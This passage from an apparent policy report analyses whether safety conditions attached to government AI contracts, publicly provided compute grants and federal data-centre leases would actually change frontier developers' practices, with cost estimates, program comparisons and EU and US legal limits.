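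Secrecy makes the burden harder to predict. In an August newsletter on the unpublished federal review, Nolan (2026) reports critics' worry that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Khan notes that there are hardly any qualified auditors, and that under OpenAI's proposal each developer would choose and pay its own. The auditor would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own framework and controls. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily and receive the same certificate as one with a much stricter framework. Khan suggests that government staff could assess the few frontier developers instead. The assessors would then not depend on the developers they assess, and more developers would probably have to change something.

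A delay before release could cost far more than either. According to Semafor, the government is requesting 30 days of early access, which may not delay release at all if the testing runs alongside the developer's own final checks. Suppose instead that a contract required the developer to hold back a finished model for 30 days.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If delaying the new model pushed all of that growth back by a month, the company would lose about a third of it, or $1.8 billion, in the quarter. The actual loss would be smaller because existing models also bring in new customers. But if only a fifth of the growth depended on the new model, the loss would still be $360 million, more than Anthropic earns from government contracts in a year.

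A security upgrade could also cost a developer more than its federal profit. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs grew by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, which implies a total of about $25 billion a year. If stricter protection of model weights added 1% to that, it would cost $250 million a year, more than even the optimistic estimate of $175 million in federal profit. The government could probably get much cheaper upgrades, such as a rule that no employee acting alone can export the weights.

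| Condition | Already compliant | Probably induced | Probably absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | Mistral, if European buyers ask | DeepSeek |
| Annual outside audit | US developers that would keep their promise in the accord | US developers that would otherwise drop their auditor | DeepSeek; Mistral, unless the contract is large |
| 30-day hold on finished models, or an upgrade costing 1% of compute | None clearly | xAI, if SpaceX's other federal work is at stake | Most others |

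The last row assumes that a developer can refuse the condition and lose only its government sales. More developers would comply if refusing also meant losing other customers, as Anthropic fears, or if several governments imposed the condition together.

### The pause pledge

Anthropic used to commit in its framework to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause commitments. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

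No federal contract rewarded these companies for keeping their pledges, so their retreat doesn't prove that rewards fail. Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough idea of how large a reward would have to be. Its revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. Suppose a three-month pause would have cost it half of that growth, or $3.4 billion. Government contracts worth $350 million a year would have offset the risk only if Anthropic thought the chance of having to pause in any year was below about 10%. A company that expects its models to become dangerous soon would probably put the chance higher.

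Anthropic was willing to lose money over other limits when, around the same time, it gave up its Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models. This fits the estimates above, because refusing the Pentagon's terms put perhaps $200 million directly at risk, while a pause could have cost billions. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic cared more about surveillance and autonomous weapons than about pausing alone.

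A pledge is awkward to reward in any case, because it requires nothing of a developer until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. A developer could collect government money for years and then drop the pledge as soon as it applied, when it would have bigger concerns than losing the contract.

A condition that applied to every large supplier would partly address the worry about competitors, since US rivals that wanted federal work would have to pause under the same circumstances. But the institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI would support a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A US agency can't use contracts to bind Chinese companies that it will never buy from.

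Buyers can more easily protect practices that they can check every year. If xAI stopped paying its outside auditor in 2028, an agency that required an annual audit report would notice when none arrived. The agency could then withhold the next contract, and the profit xAI lost might well exceed the auditor's fee.

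## Conditions on publicly provided compute

When governments give away computing time, the recipients are mostly university groups, hospitals, charities and young companies, so a safety condition on that time would mainly affect them rather than frontier developers.

### The programs and their users

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the US program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners so far. NSF has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). The center will run a shared portal and help users, but the computing power comes from university machines, other federal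 facilities and companies.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists federally supported machines at five university centers, with a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100-class chips and a larger number of older chips. Another federal program, ACCESS, also allocates time on some of these machines. Companies "may be eligible" for NAIRR resources. NAIRR users must work through an eligible organization in the US, finish within 12 months and make their research products openly available.

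At least two reviewers judge each NAIRR research proposal on criteria that include its feasibility, the team's experience and the team's need for the computing power. None of the criteria concerns the applicant's safety practices. NAIRR does favor projects that make AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, but this preference supports people who already want to do safety research, without requiring other applicants to take safety precautions.

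Isambard-AI, a University of Bristol supercomputer that is part of the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), has 5,448 Nvidia chips, four times the H100-class total of the five American centers. Zenith, at Cambridge, replaced an older machine on the AIRR list in October 2026. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, gives the terms for small projects as of that month. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* adds that every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

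Programs usually measure awards in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI.

| Program | Main resource | Who can apply | Award | Price | Terms closest to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | 1,360 H100-class chips on federally supported machines, plus older chips and company donations | US researchers and teachers; some companies | Varies; up to 12 months | Free | Preference for research on security and trust |
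| AIRR, general routes (UK) | 5,448 chips at Isambard-AI, plus Zenith | UK research bodies, charities and companies | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Free, but companies must fund the rest of the project | Research-security rules; the largest call also scores responsible research |
| AIRR, start-up route (UK) | The same national resource | Start-ups with AI research in the UK | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | No charge for the hours | Due diligence; compliance with the law, including copyright |

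Other governments run or plan similar programs. The EU's AI Factories, centers built around publicly funded supercomputers, serve start-ups and smaller companies as well as researchers. India pays part of the commercial price of GPU time for eligible users. A discount gives a government less leverage than free time does. If it pays 40% of a $250,000 bill, a user who rejects its terms loses $100,000 rather than the full $250,000. California is still planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster provided for in the state's law on large AI models, so it could write safety terms before anyone depends on the machines.

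The UK comes closest to having a scored safety criterion. The *AI open access call* (2026), for awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, asked how applicants would manage "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". The other three criteria were scientific merit, ambition and experience with this kind of computing.

Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and each had to rate up to five or forfeit their own. A fusion researcher can judge whether a safety plan sounds sensible, but probably can't tell whether a model trained on genetic data needs a dangerous-capability test. The organizers then sorted the proposals into three tiers and chose partly at random among the stronger ones. A better safety answer would help an applicant only if it moved the proposal up a tier.

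Start-ups can also apply for computing time through Sovereign AI, the government's fund for British AI companies. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria: strategic relevance, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for the compute. Safety isn't one of them, although "trust & assurance" is among the fields the fund wants to support.

### Would frontier developers accept conditions for it?

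Some frontier developers already take part in these programs, but as suppliers. Dahan and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that give NAIRR researchers access to their models, and Government Executive (2026) also names Nvidia and Microsoft as partners. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among 24 companies that signed memorandums in December 2025 on the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI.

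The government could ask these partners for better safety practices in return for taking part in the programs, but companies that donate services can easily stop. By January 2026, Amazon, Google and Nvidia had their cloud offers to NAIRR "on pause", whatever the reason. An expensive condition would be more likely to lead the companies to stop offering researchers these services than to change how they develop models.

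Frontier developers would gain very little from using public compute. The UK's largest open-access award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is enough to run 160 chips for a year. UK-registered businesses of any size could apply for the smallest awards in UKRI (2025), so the UK arm of a frontier developer could have asked for 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about five chips for three months.

Planned machines won't change this. The UK government is spending £750 million on a new AIRR supercomputer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026). It should draw up to 10 megawatts of power in early 2028 and 20 to 30 megawatts by 2029–30. A US order that speeds up permits for big private data centers applies only to those that need more than 100 megawatts, over three times what the finished British machine would use. The £750 million, roughly $1 billion,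 would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

Start-ups want public compute much more. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in the first three months. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million GPU-hours in a year, with every chip running continuously and no other users. Applicants may have asked for more than they needed, since asking was free, but even a quarter of the hours requested would be a large share of the machine's annual capacity.

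This shows that a program could impose a safety condition, lose many applicants and still use all its computing time, though it doesn't prove that start-ups would pay for safety work to get that time. But the remaining applicants might be only those that already complied. If 40 of 200 applicants already had a safety evaluation and the program had time for only 30 projects, it could fill every place from those 40 without any firm changing its practice.

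The strongest case for conditions changing a firm's behavior is a start-up that may later become a frontier developer. Sovereign AI says some of its applicants are building frontier models. A 20-person company that needs public compute is less able to refuse a condition than it will be once it has its own data centers. It might also keep testing its models after the award ends, despite the recurring cost, much as employers kept hiring practices they had adopted under Executive Order 11246.

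### A grant of 100,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a start-up wins 100,000 GPU-hours, which is in the middle of the range that UKRI offered on its Innovator route until January 2026. If the start-up would otherwise rent similar chips for $2.50 an hour, the grant is worth $250,000.

The $2.50 is an assumption, but government spending suggests it is about right. The UK will have invested over £350 million in Isambard-AI and Zenith by 2030. If £350 million paid for Isambard-AI alone, and it ran at full capacity for five years, each GPU-hour would cost about £1.47, or roughly $2. Idle time would raise that figure, and counting Zenith's hours would lower it.

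A modest safety evaluation might take an engineer two months. At a salary of $150,000 a year, that costs $25,000, or 10% of the grant. Suppose a full outside audit costs $500,000, the cheapest in the earlier example of ten firms. That is twice the grant, so the start-up would do better to rent the chips. Auditing a frontier developer, at the rough estimate of $20 million, would cost 80 times the grant.

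| Award | GPU-hours | Value at $2.50 an hour | $25,000 evaluation, as a share of the award | $500,000 audit, as a share of the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway route | 10,000 | $25,000 | 100% | 2,000% |
| UK Rapid Access route | 20,000 | $50,000 | 50% | 1,000% |
| Illustration | 100,000 | $250,000 | 10% | 200% |
| Award to Cosine | 500,000 | $1.25 million | 2% | 40% |
| Largest start-up award | 1 million | $2.5 million | 1% | 20% |
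| Largest open-access award | 1.4 million | $3.5 million | 0.7% | 14% |

If the market price were $5 an hour, the audit would cost as much as the 100,000-hour grant was worth, so the start-up would still gain nothing by accepting the condition. Cosine, a London company that builds coding models, could afford either check under these assumptions, because it won 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI in April 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). The government's venture fund also secured an option to join Cosine's next funding round. If it invests, the government can still ask about safety as a shareholder after the computing time runs out.

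Many applicants don't win anything. If the start-up must finish the evaluation before it applies, a $25,000 evaluation is worth the cost only if the chance of winning is at least 10%. On the Rapid Access route, which UKRI reserves for small and medium-sized businesses, the chance would have to be at least 50%.

The program could instead ask for the evaluation after it makes the award. UKRI has already staged awards for another purpose. On its Innovator route, it withheld the full award until a project had proved that its use of the machine was feasible, usually through an earlier, smaller award. The program could release 20,000 of the 100,000 hours at first and the rest after the start-up had tested an early version of its model. Unsuccessful applicants would then not have to pay for an evaluation, and the start-up would have a working model to test.

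Who pays also depends on the UK's subsidy rules. When a small company uses free computing time to develop a product, that time can make up no more than 45% of the project's eligible costs. The start-up in the example would have to run a project with eligible costs of at least $556,000 and find $306,000 of that itself. If UKRI accepted the $25,000 evaluation as an eligible cost, the company could count it towards the $306,000, so the evaluation might not add to its total spending. But the awards include no cash, so the company couldn't use the grant to pay an outside evaluator.

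### When the rule keeps out the wrong users

The users least able to afford a fixed cost often have the least dangerous models. DSIT gives the example of Astronomical AI, a British company that used Isambard-AI to train models on CT scans for lung cancer diagnosis. A model that marks tumors on a scan can make medical mistakes, but it can't give a novice instructions for making a pathogen. A dangerous-capability test written for chatbots would cost its developer money without finding any dangerous capabilities.

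Suppose a hospital group applies for 20,000 hours to train such a model, and a well-funded start-up applies for a million to train a general-purpose one. If both need a $500,000 audit, the hospital group drops out, because the audit costs ten times as much as its computing time. For the start-up, the audit costs only 20% as much as the computing time, so it pays and gets its hours. The program's records would show that every user had an audit, but the rule would have excluded the safer project. It might also have left the riskier one unchanged, if the start-up's investors had already insisted on an audit.

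Tying requirements to project size would help, since large training runs tend to produce more capable models. A program could require an evaluation only for projects that use more than 100,000 hours of compute. But hours are a crude measure of danger. That threshold would exempt a team that used a few thousand hours to adapt an existing open model to design proteins, and it would cover a climate group that used a million hours on forecasts. Reviewers would still have to check each project's purpose.

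### What the operator can see

A condition on publicly provided compute can apply to the applicant, the project or the use of the machine. The operator can check some of these more fully than others.

| Condition applies to | Example | What the operator can check | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | The company has a published safety framework | Documents at the time of the award | Whether staff follow the framework elsewhere |
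| The project | The team tests its model before sharing it | The proposal, progress reports and test results | Undeclared changes to what the model is for |
| The use of the machine | Only approved people run approved work | Accounts, hours, data transfers and running programs | What happens to the model once it leaves |

Conditions on the applicant suit companies better than universities. A start-up with one model can describe its safety practices in full, but a university has thousands of researchers who work separately. A rule covering the whole institution could make a materials scientist's computing time depend on how the computer science department handles chatbot safety.

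Current terms mostly concern the project and the machine. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI allow only the use that the applicant described. Users vouch for the accuracy of their answers in any due diligence assessment and must follow AI law and British and American export controls. The university can ask for information about a user's data and results to check compliance. It can suspend access if a user seems to be breaking the terms, and halt a running program to protect the system or the university's legitimate interests.

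The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives each person a separate identity for each project, so the operator can trace unusual use to an individual. The policy also bans mining cryptocurrency for non-research purposes, and penalties for serious misuse can include losing access. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* likewise limits users to approved work and lets the operators suspend them.

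Knowing who uses public compute and for how many hours doesn't reveal a model's purpose. Training a model to recognize proteins in healthy tissue can look much like training one to design toxins, unless somebody examines the data and code. Constant inspection would expose private research and require specialist staff. Spot checks on the few projects that could produce dangerous models seem more practical, and the University of Bristol's right to request information would probably be enough to start them.

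A rule about location is easier to enforce. Empire AI, a computing consortium of research institutions, bars remote access from a list of restricted countries. An operator can block many such connections automatically, though a determined user could still disguise their location.

The operator can no longer monitor a model once a user copies it to another computer. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant that paid for Isambard-AI, lets UKRI ask the university for information about the project's results for seven years after the grant ends. A program could put a similar duty on anyone who trained a powerful model, but it would then depend on what they chose to report.

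Both NAIRR and Isambard-AI require users to share their results, which could work against safety. Sharing is a sensible return on public money when the result is a tumor detector, but publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon would defeat any effort to keep them secure. A safety condition would therefore need an exception to the duty to publish.

The ban on commercial use in the University of Bristol's terms is another weak point, because the Rapid Access route exists to help companies develop products before launch. The two may be compatible if UKRI's award terms take precedence, or if developing a product doesn't count as commercial use. A start-up can't sensibly plan around a safety rule without knowing which document governs.

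Security conditions could apply to whoever runs the machine instead of to its users. DSIT wants the host of its new supercomputer to hold recognized security certificates, or to have a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028, and to meet a tougher standard designed for supercomputers. Everyone who trains a model there would benefit without paying for a security audit. These conditions wouldn't protect users fully, because users of Isambard-AI remain responsible for securing their own accounts, and a thief could use a researcher's login to get access without entering the building.

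Monitoring is harder when researchers use commercial clouds. The *Cloud access call* (2026) offered UK researchers credits to spend with approved cloud companies, and Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) describes the company's gift of a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. In both cases the cloud company holds the usage records, so the government would need the company to agree to report misuse or stop a project.

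### Land, power and permits

Frontier developers need sites for data centers, permission to build and enough electricity to run them. A government that controls any of these has something developers want much more than free computing time on a university machine.

The US came closest to using this leverage in January 2025, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It offered developers leases on federal land for large AI data centers. In return, they would have had to meet security standards that covered model weights as well as buildings, and take part in evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. They would also have had to bring new clean power sources.

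President Trump revoked the order six months later, before a developer could have built a large data center and shown whether the terms changed its behavior. The order therefore provides almost no evidence about additionality. Covington, a law firm, notes that the replacement, Executive Order 14318, kept the emphasis on fast permits and federal land. It offers financial support, simpler permits and environmental waivers to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, and directs the Departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense to find sites. Covington mentions no duty to evaluate models in its account of these benefits. Agencies could still put security terms in individual leases, but developers would then face different terms at different sites.

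Later policy relies more on cooperation. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It* (2026) explains that the national security memorandum of June 2026 tells defense, energy and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with "willing companies". The partners would share intelligence about threats, vet staff, test models together and strengthen data centers against attack. The companies most willing to join may be those that already take security seriously, which would create a selection effect.

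The same memorandum asked only for a roadmap for high-security AI computing facilities and a national security test range. Even a frontier developer might want to use these, because it can't easily create a classified test site on its own. If the government eventually gave companies access, it could require them to fix serious problems that the tests found.

The value of a federal site depends on the developer's next-best choice. Suppose leasing federal land lets a developer open a data center three months earlier than it could on private land, and the center earns a profit of $50 million a month. The lease is then worth $150 million. The developer would accept a $20 million audit as a condition of the lease, but would choose the private site if the condition were a $250 million security upgrade. If the federal site saved six months, the lease would be worth $300 million and the developer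 would accept the upgrade.

Either sum is far more than Anthropic's profit on government contracts, which may be under $30 million a year. But the lease is worth much less wherever private land and power are easy to get. States that compete for data centers could also undercut a federal condition by offering fast permits without that condition.

A condition tied to a site can miss a developer's riskiest models. Executive Order 14141 would have covered models developed on federal land, so a developer could have trained its riskiest model at a private data center and used the one on federal land to serve customers. Living wage rules that cover only city work have the same gap. Applying the condition to the whole firm would close the gap, but many developers would then prefer private land.

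Inspectors can see whether a data center has guards, locked server rooms and controls on who enters. A power meter shows roughly how heavily the machines are being used, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The government would need access to the developer's records to know which models it had to evaluate, and it would have to require that access in the lease.

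The government's bargaining position is strongest before construction starts. Once a developer has spent billions of dollars on a site, the government will hesitate to close it over a late evaluation, and the developer knows this. A lease could release land and power in stages, so that the developer gets approval for a second building only if it has kept its promises at the first.

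## Design choices and legal limits

Releasing land and power in stages gives a developer a reason to keep its promises after signing a lease. Officials who write AI contracts make similar choices about how a condition works. These choices largely determine whether the condition changes developers' behavior or only rewards those that already comply. Most of them also have drawbacks for the government, such as fewer bidders, higher prices or more work.

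### Where to set the standard

A standard can change the practices of only those developers that fall short of it and can afford to meet it. In Los Angeles, the living wage raised pay at cleaning and security firms but not at engineering firms, whose staff already earned far more. Before writing the requirement, officials should therefore find out what developers already do, then set it a little above common practice.

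The main danger is setting the requirement too high. In the earlier ten-firm example, a stricter standard raised additionality but left fewer firms with audits. An agency that buys frontier models has about five American developers to choose from, so losing even two would hurt competition. Officials who ask developers what is feasible will also hear from companies that want the requirement to match what they already do.

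A demanding requirement might read, "Before the award, the supplier must run a human uplift trial on the general-purpose model it offers, and give the agency the full results." Anthropic reported such a trial with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the requirement is feasible. It would change the behavior of any developer that doesn't already run one on each model it sells. It would also delay the award, because recruiting participants and running the trial take time.

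### A floor, points or both

An eligibility floor makes a developer comply or lose the sale. A scored criterion instead sets a price on not complying. Suppose an agency gives 10 of 100 points for safety and 50 for price, and calculates each bidder's price score as 50 × (lowest price ÷ bidder's price). A bidder with no safety points can draw level with a fully compliant rival, other things being equal, if it is cheaper by

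discount = safety points ÷ price points = 10 ÷ 50 = 20%

If the rival bids $20 million, the safety points are worth $4 million to the other bidder. If that bidder were confident of winning, it would pay for a $2 million audit to get the points, but not for a $20 million audit.

Scoring bidders on safety has little effect when their marks barely differ. If inexperienced evaluators give every bidder 7 or 8 points out of 10, a better safety score is worth at most a 2% price discount. The EU's planned procurement law would not prevent this. According to the Commission's announcement in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026), quality would make up at least 30% of the score in most tenders, but buyers would have full discretion over which quality criteria to use. They could therefore still give safety no weight.

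None of the earlier evidence directly compares a floor with scored criteria. In one survey, about a fifth of firms slowed their security work when the Pentagon suspended the CMMC floor. The closest evidence on scored criteria is that German firms introduced more green products after winning contracts with environmental criteria, though selection could partly explain this.

An agency can set a floor of cheap protections that every bidder must meet and award points for more expensive ones. A solicitation might say, "No employee acting alone may be able to export the model's weights. Bidders earn up to 10 points for an independent review of their safety tests." Tillipman expects scored criteria like the second to become requirements over time, so that "today's discriminator can become tomorrow's floor." Developers who agree with her have a reason to comply early, even if the points alone don't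 justify the cost.

### A schedule of rising standards

A fixed requirement has less effect as more of the market meets it, as with the Los Angeles living wage. A published schedule for tightening the requirement can keep it stricter than normal practice, while giving developers time to prepare and letting them spread the cost over several contracts.

| From | The supplier must |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | Give the agency its own dangerous-capability test results for the model it supplies |
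| January 2029 | Have an accredited outside assessor repeat a sample of those tests |
| January 2030 | Let the assessor finish before staff outside the testing team use a new model |

The 2028 step would change little at the largest developers, but the results would help officials judge whether the later steps are realistic.

The dates have to be in the contract itself, because a supplier could otherwise keep its old terms for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) found that some state AI contracts last a decade or more. In the EU, writing the steps into the contract also helps the buyer avoid holding a new competition when the steps take effect.

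Schedules fail when suppliers don't believe they will be kept. The Pentagon's suspension of outside certification under CMMC hurt the firms that had prepared on time and rewarded those that had waited. A legislature could make such a suspension harder by putting the dates in a statute. But AI tests go out of date quickly, so the statute should name the body that chooses the tests and leave the details to it.

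### What counts as proof

Self-attestation costs the least, but it proved unreliable among defense suppliers. The best alternative depends on the practice.

Officials can test a model's abilities by using it. Tillipman points out that the government can assess any model, whether or not its developer volunteers. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for agencies that want to test and adopt AI, so one government test could serve many buyers. The main weakness of such testing is that a developer may train its model to do well on the test.

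To find out who can copy a model's weights, an assessor has to visit the company, examine its access controls and try to get around them. Tests of the model's answers can't provide that information. To keep the assessor independent of the developer, a contract could include these terms: "Each year, an assessor chosen by the agency will inspect the controls on the model's weights. Suppliers will pay into a common fund that covers the assessors' fees."

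The agency would then have to accredit assessors and manage the fund, and it might face the same shortage of assessors as CMMC. If the assessors could visit only a quarter of suppliers each year, the agency could choose the suppliers at random, so that none could count on being left out.

Incident reports are the hardest to verify because an auditor may never learn that an incident took place. The government will probably have to rely on self-attestation, backed by heavy penalties for false statements and rewards for whistleblowers.

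### Help for small suppliers

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the median contract in a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts from 2023 was worth about $1 million. At a 10% margin, the supplier would earn $100,000, half of what CMMC certification would have cost the five-person contractor that testified to Congress. A condition with high fixed costs would leave such contracts to large companies. Small firms seem to respond to conditions they can afford to meet, since small and medium-sized firms accounted for the increase in green products in Germany.

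The cheapest way to help small firms is to stop asking for the same evidence twice: "A supplier that builds on another company's model may submit that developer's current certificate, and must test only what it has changed." States often buy jointly, with one state negotiating a contract that others can adopt. A small firm could then prove its compliance once for all of them, though a badly written clause would spread just as easily.

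The Federation wants vendors to provide standard fact sheets about their AI systems before they win or renew a contract. A small firm could afford to fill one in, but it would be self-attestation unless somebody checked it.

Governments could also pay for audits. Suppose a government gives 50 small suppliers $100,000 each for an audit, and 30 of them would have had one anyway. It spends $5 million for 20 additional audits, or $250,000 each. If it could identify the 30, it could save $3 million by not paying them, but other firms would then learn to delay audits until they got a subsidy.

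Exempting small suppliers altogether would give large developers a reason to sell through small resellers. Any exemption should therefore depend on who trained the model rather than who signs the contract.

### How much of the company a clause covers

A developer makes most decisions about training, testing and weight security for the whole company. It may also build a government version of its product, with separate servers and different filters. A contract clause limited to that version covers those servers and filters but may not affect the company's main safety practices.

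A developer might keep one copy of a model's weights on a well-guarded government server and another on a research cluster from which 300 engineers can download it. The developer could comply with a clause about the government server, and a thief could still get the same model by bribing one of the engineers.

| The clause covers | What it can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The government's version | Tests and security for the service officials use | Other copies of the weights, and the model without the government's filters |
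| The model supplied, in every copy | Tests of the underlying model, and security wherever its weights are stored | Models that the developer keeps for itself or sells only to others |
| The whole firm | The same duties for every model the developer trains | Affiliated companies, unless the clause names them |

Applying safety conditions to every copy of the model supplied to the government is a useful compromise. The government and private customers usually share an underlying model, so testing and securing that model protects everyone. But the developer could sell the government last year's model and keep a more dangerous one for its own research.

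Only conditions that cover the whole firm close that gap. They would also stop a developer from reserving its best-tested model for the government, a problem also seen with living wage rules that cover only hours on city work. The best evidence that whole-firm conditions can work comes from the early decades of Executive Order 11246.

Applying the conditions to a whole firm multiplies the cost of compliance without making the contract more valuable. Based on the earlier rough estimates, Anthropic would probably give up its government contracts rather than pay for a major company-wide security upgrade. The government would also need access to parts of a firm unrelated to the purchase, and it could abuse that access, for instance to punish a developer for restricting how its AI is used.

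Applying a condition to the whole firm makes most sense when the practice costs little to extend. For example, a clause could read: "The supplier and its affiliates must tell CAISI within 72 hours if anyone steals, or tries to steal, the weights of any of their frontier models."

### The EU's link to the contract

Directive 2014/24/EU, which governs most large public purchases in the EU, requires conditions to be linked to the contract's subject matter. Recital 97 lets buyers consider how the supplier makes the product, even if the process doesn't physically change the product, but the recital rules out conditions about "general corporate policy". For example, a city can ask for fair-trade coffee, but it can't require the seller to have a policy of buying everything responsibly. In a 2012 case about Dutch coffee machines, under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice accepted fair-trade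 origin as something buyers could reward. It rejected a general requirement that suppliers act sustainably and responsibly, partly because it was too vague.

An agency could probably require tests of the underlying model it is buying, since training is how the developer makes that model. It could also argue for protecting every copy of the weights, because an attacker with a stolen copy could look for weaknesses in the system the agency uses. A duty to test every model the company trains looks much more like general corporate policy. This reading fits the recital, but it is not settled law.

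On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive. Buyers still could not impose requirements about general corporate policy, according to *The proposed EU Procurement Act*, an analysis by the Swedish human rights group Swedwatch. The proposal states more clearly that they can consider the conditions under which a supplier makes a product. A leaked draft of the Commission's text also accepted indirect links to the contract, which McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* suggests would settle doubts about conditions on supply chains.

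A company's safety framework is hard to classify, because it applies to the whole firm but also shapes the model being sold. Swedwatch sees the same ambiguity in human rights policies. Swedish regions have asked suppliers for such policies for years, but less confident buyers may fear a legal challenge. An AI buyer could reduce that risk by asking how the developer applied its framework to the model it is buying.

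Buyers may have more discretion on security grounds. Under the proposal, a buyer that learns a bidder presents a security concern for the EU or a member state could assume that the bidder lacks the necessary professional ability, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime*. A buyer might try to use this rule against a developer that protects its model weights badly, though proposals about foreign influence and critical infrastructure suggest that the Commission had other threats in mind.

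The current EU procurement directive will probably govern AI purchases until about 2030. Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports that in late November the European Parliament had yet to choose the member who will lead its work on the proposed regulation. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*, and Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* says the rules would apply two years after they enter into force. Defense and security contracts have a separate directive, which is being reformed separately, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Overhaul Of EU Public Procurement Rules* (2026) explains.

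The procurement directive doesn't usually cover grants. A European program that gives away computing time could therefore ask more freely about an applicant's whole business, as long as it followed the rules on state aid and equal treatment. But applicants to such programs are mostly researchers and small companies, so conditions on grants would give the government less influence over frontier developers than conditions on contracts.

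### Limits on US agencies and the president

US procurement law allows an agency to include restrictive requirements only to the extent that its needs require them or another law authorizes them. A developer that thinks a requirement is too restrictive can protest to GAO, which asks whether the agency has a reasonable explanation. An agency can easily explain why it wants tests of the model that will answer questions about benefits, but it would struggle to explain why the developer must also test a video generator the agency will never use.

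Congress could remove most of this difficulty by authorizing a whole-firm condition. A president acting alone has to rely mainly on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set purchasing policies that he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" system. Courts have disagreed about how far that power extends.

In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), a federal appeals court upheld President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that didn't follow his wage and price guidelines. The condition covered the companies' general conduct, but the court found it closely enough connected to what the government paid for goods. President Biden relied on the same law in 2021 when he required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three appeals courts concluded he had probably exceeded his authority. A fourth disagreed, but later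 withdrew its decision because Biden had ended the requirement. Appeals courts also split over his minimum wage for contractors.

A president who wanted a safety condition would therefore do better to argue that poorly secured or untested AI systems cost agencies money than that they endanger the public. The argument is strong for the models agencies use but weaker for a developer's other work. The same limit could protect developers from a president seeking to punish them for their own restrictions, though he might claim extra powers in national security cases. Tillipman notes that contractors are already in court over the administration's certification on diversity programs, which raises a similar question about what the government can demand in return for its business.

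### Limits on US states

States may not use their purchases to enforce policy in areas that federal law controls. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred companies from state contracts for three years if they had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The court found that Wisconsin was punishing companies for their general conduct, a role federal labor law left to federal authorities, and rejected the state's argument that it was only choosing whom to buy from.

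The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbor and required its contractors to accept an agreement with the construction unions that included a ban on strikes. The Court allowed the requirement because the agency was acting like a private owner who wanted one project to run smoothly.

California would have a stronger legal case for requiring tests of a model it was buying than for barring every developer that had broken safety rules anywhere. But *Gould* depended on federal labor law, which leaves states unusually little room to act. *Gould*'s importance for AI will depend on whether Congress passes a law that displaces state rules, and whether that law exempts state purchasing. A specific federal law can be enough to override a state's purchasing rules. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that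 penalized bidders for doing business in Burma, because Congress had passed its own sanctions.

### An evaluation a government could run

A government could test whether a safety condition changes what developers do by planning a study before it announces the condition. A statistics office, separate from the officials who award contracts, would list every company that could supply the AI systems and ask each for dated evidence of its current practices, such as test reports and auditors' letters. The survey should cover many practices so that companies can't guess which one the government is about to require and adopt it early.

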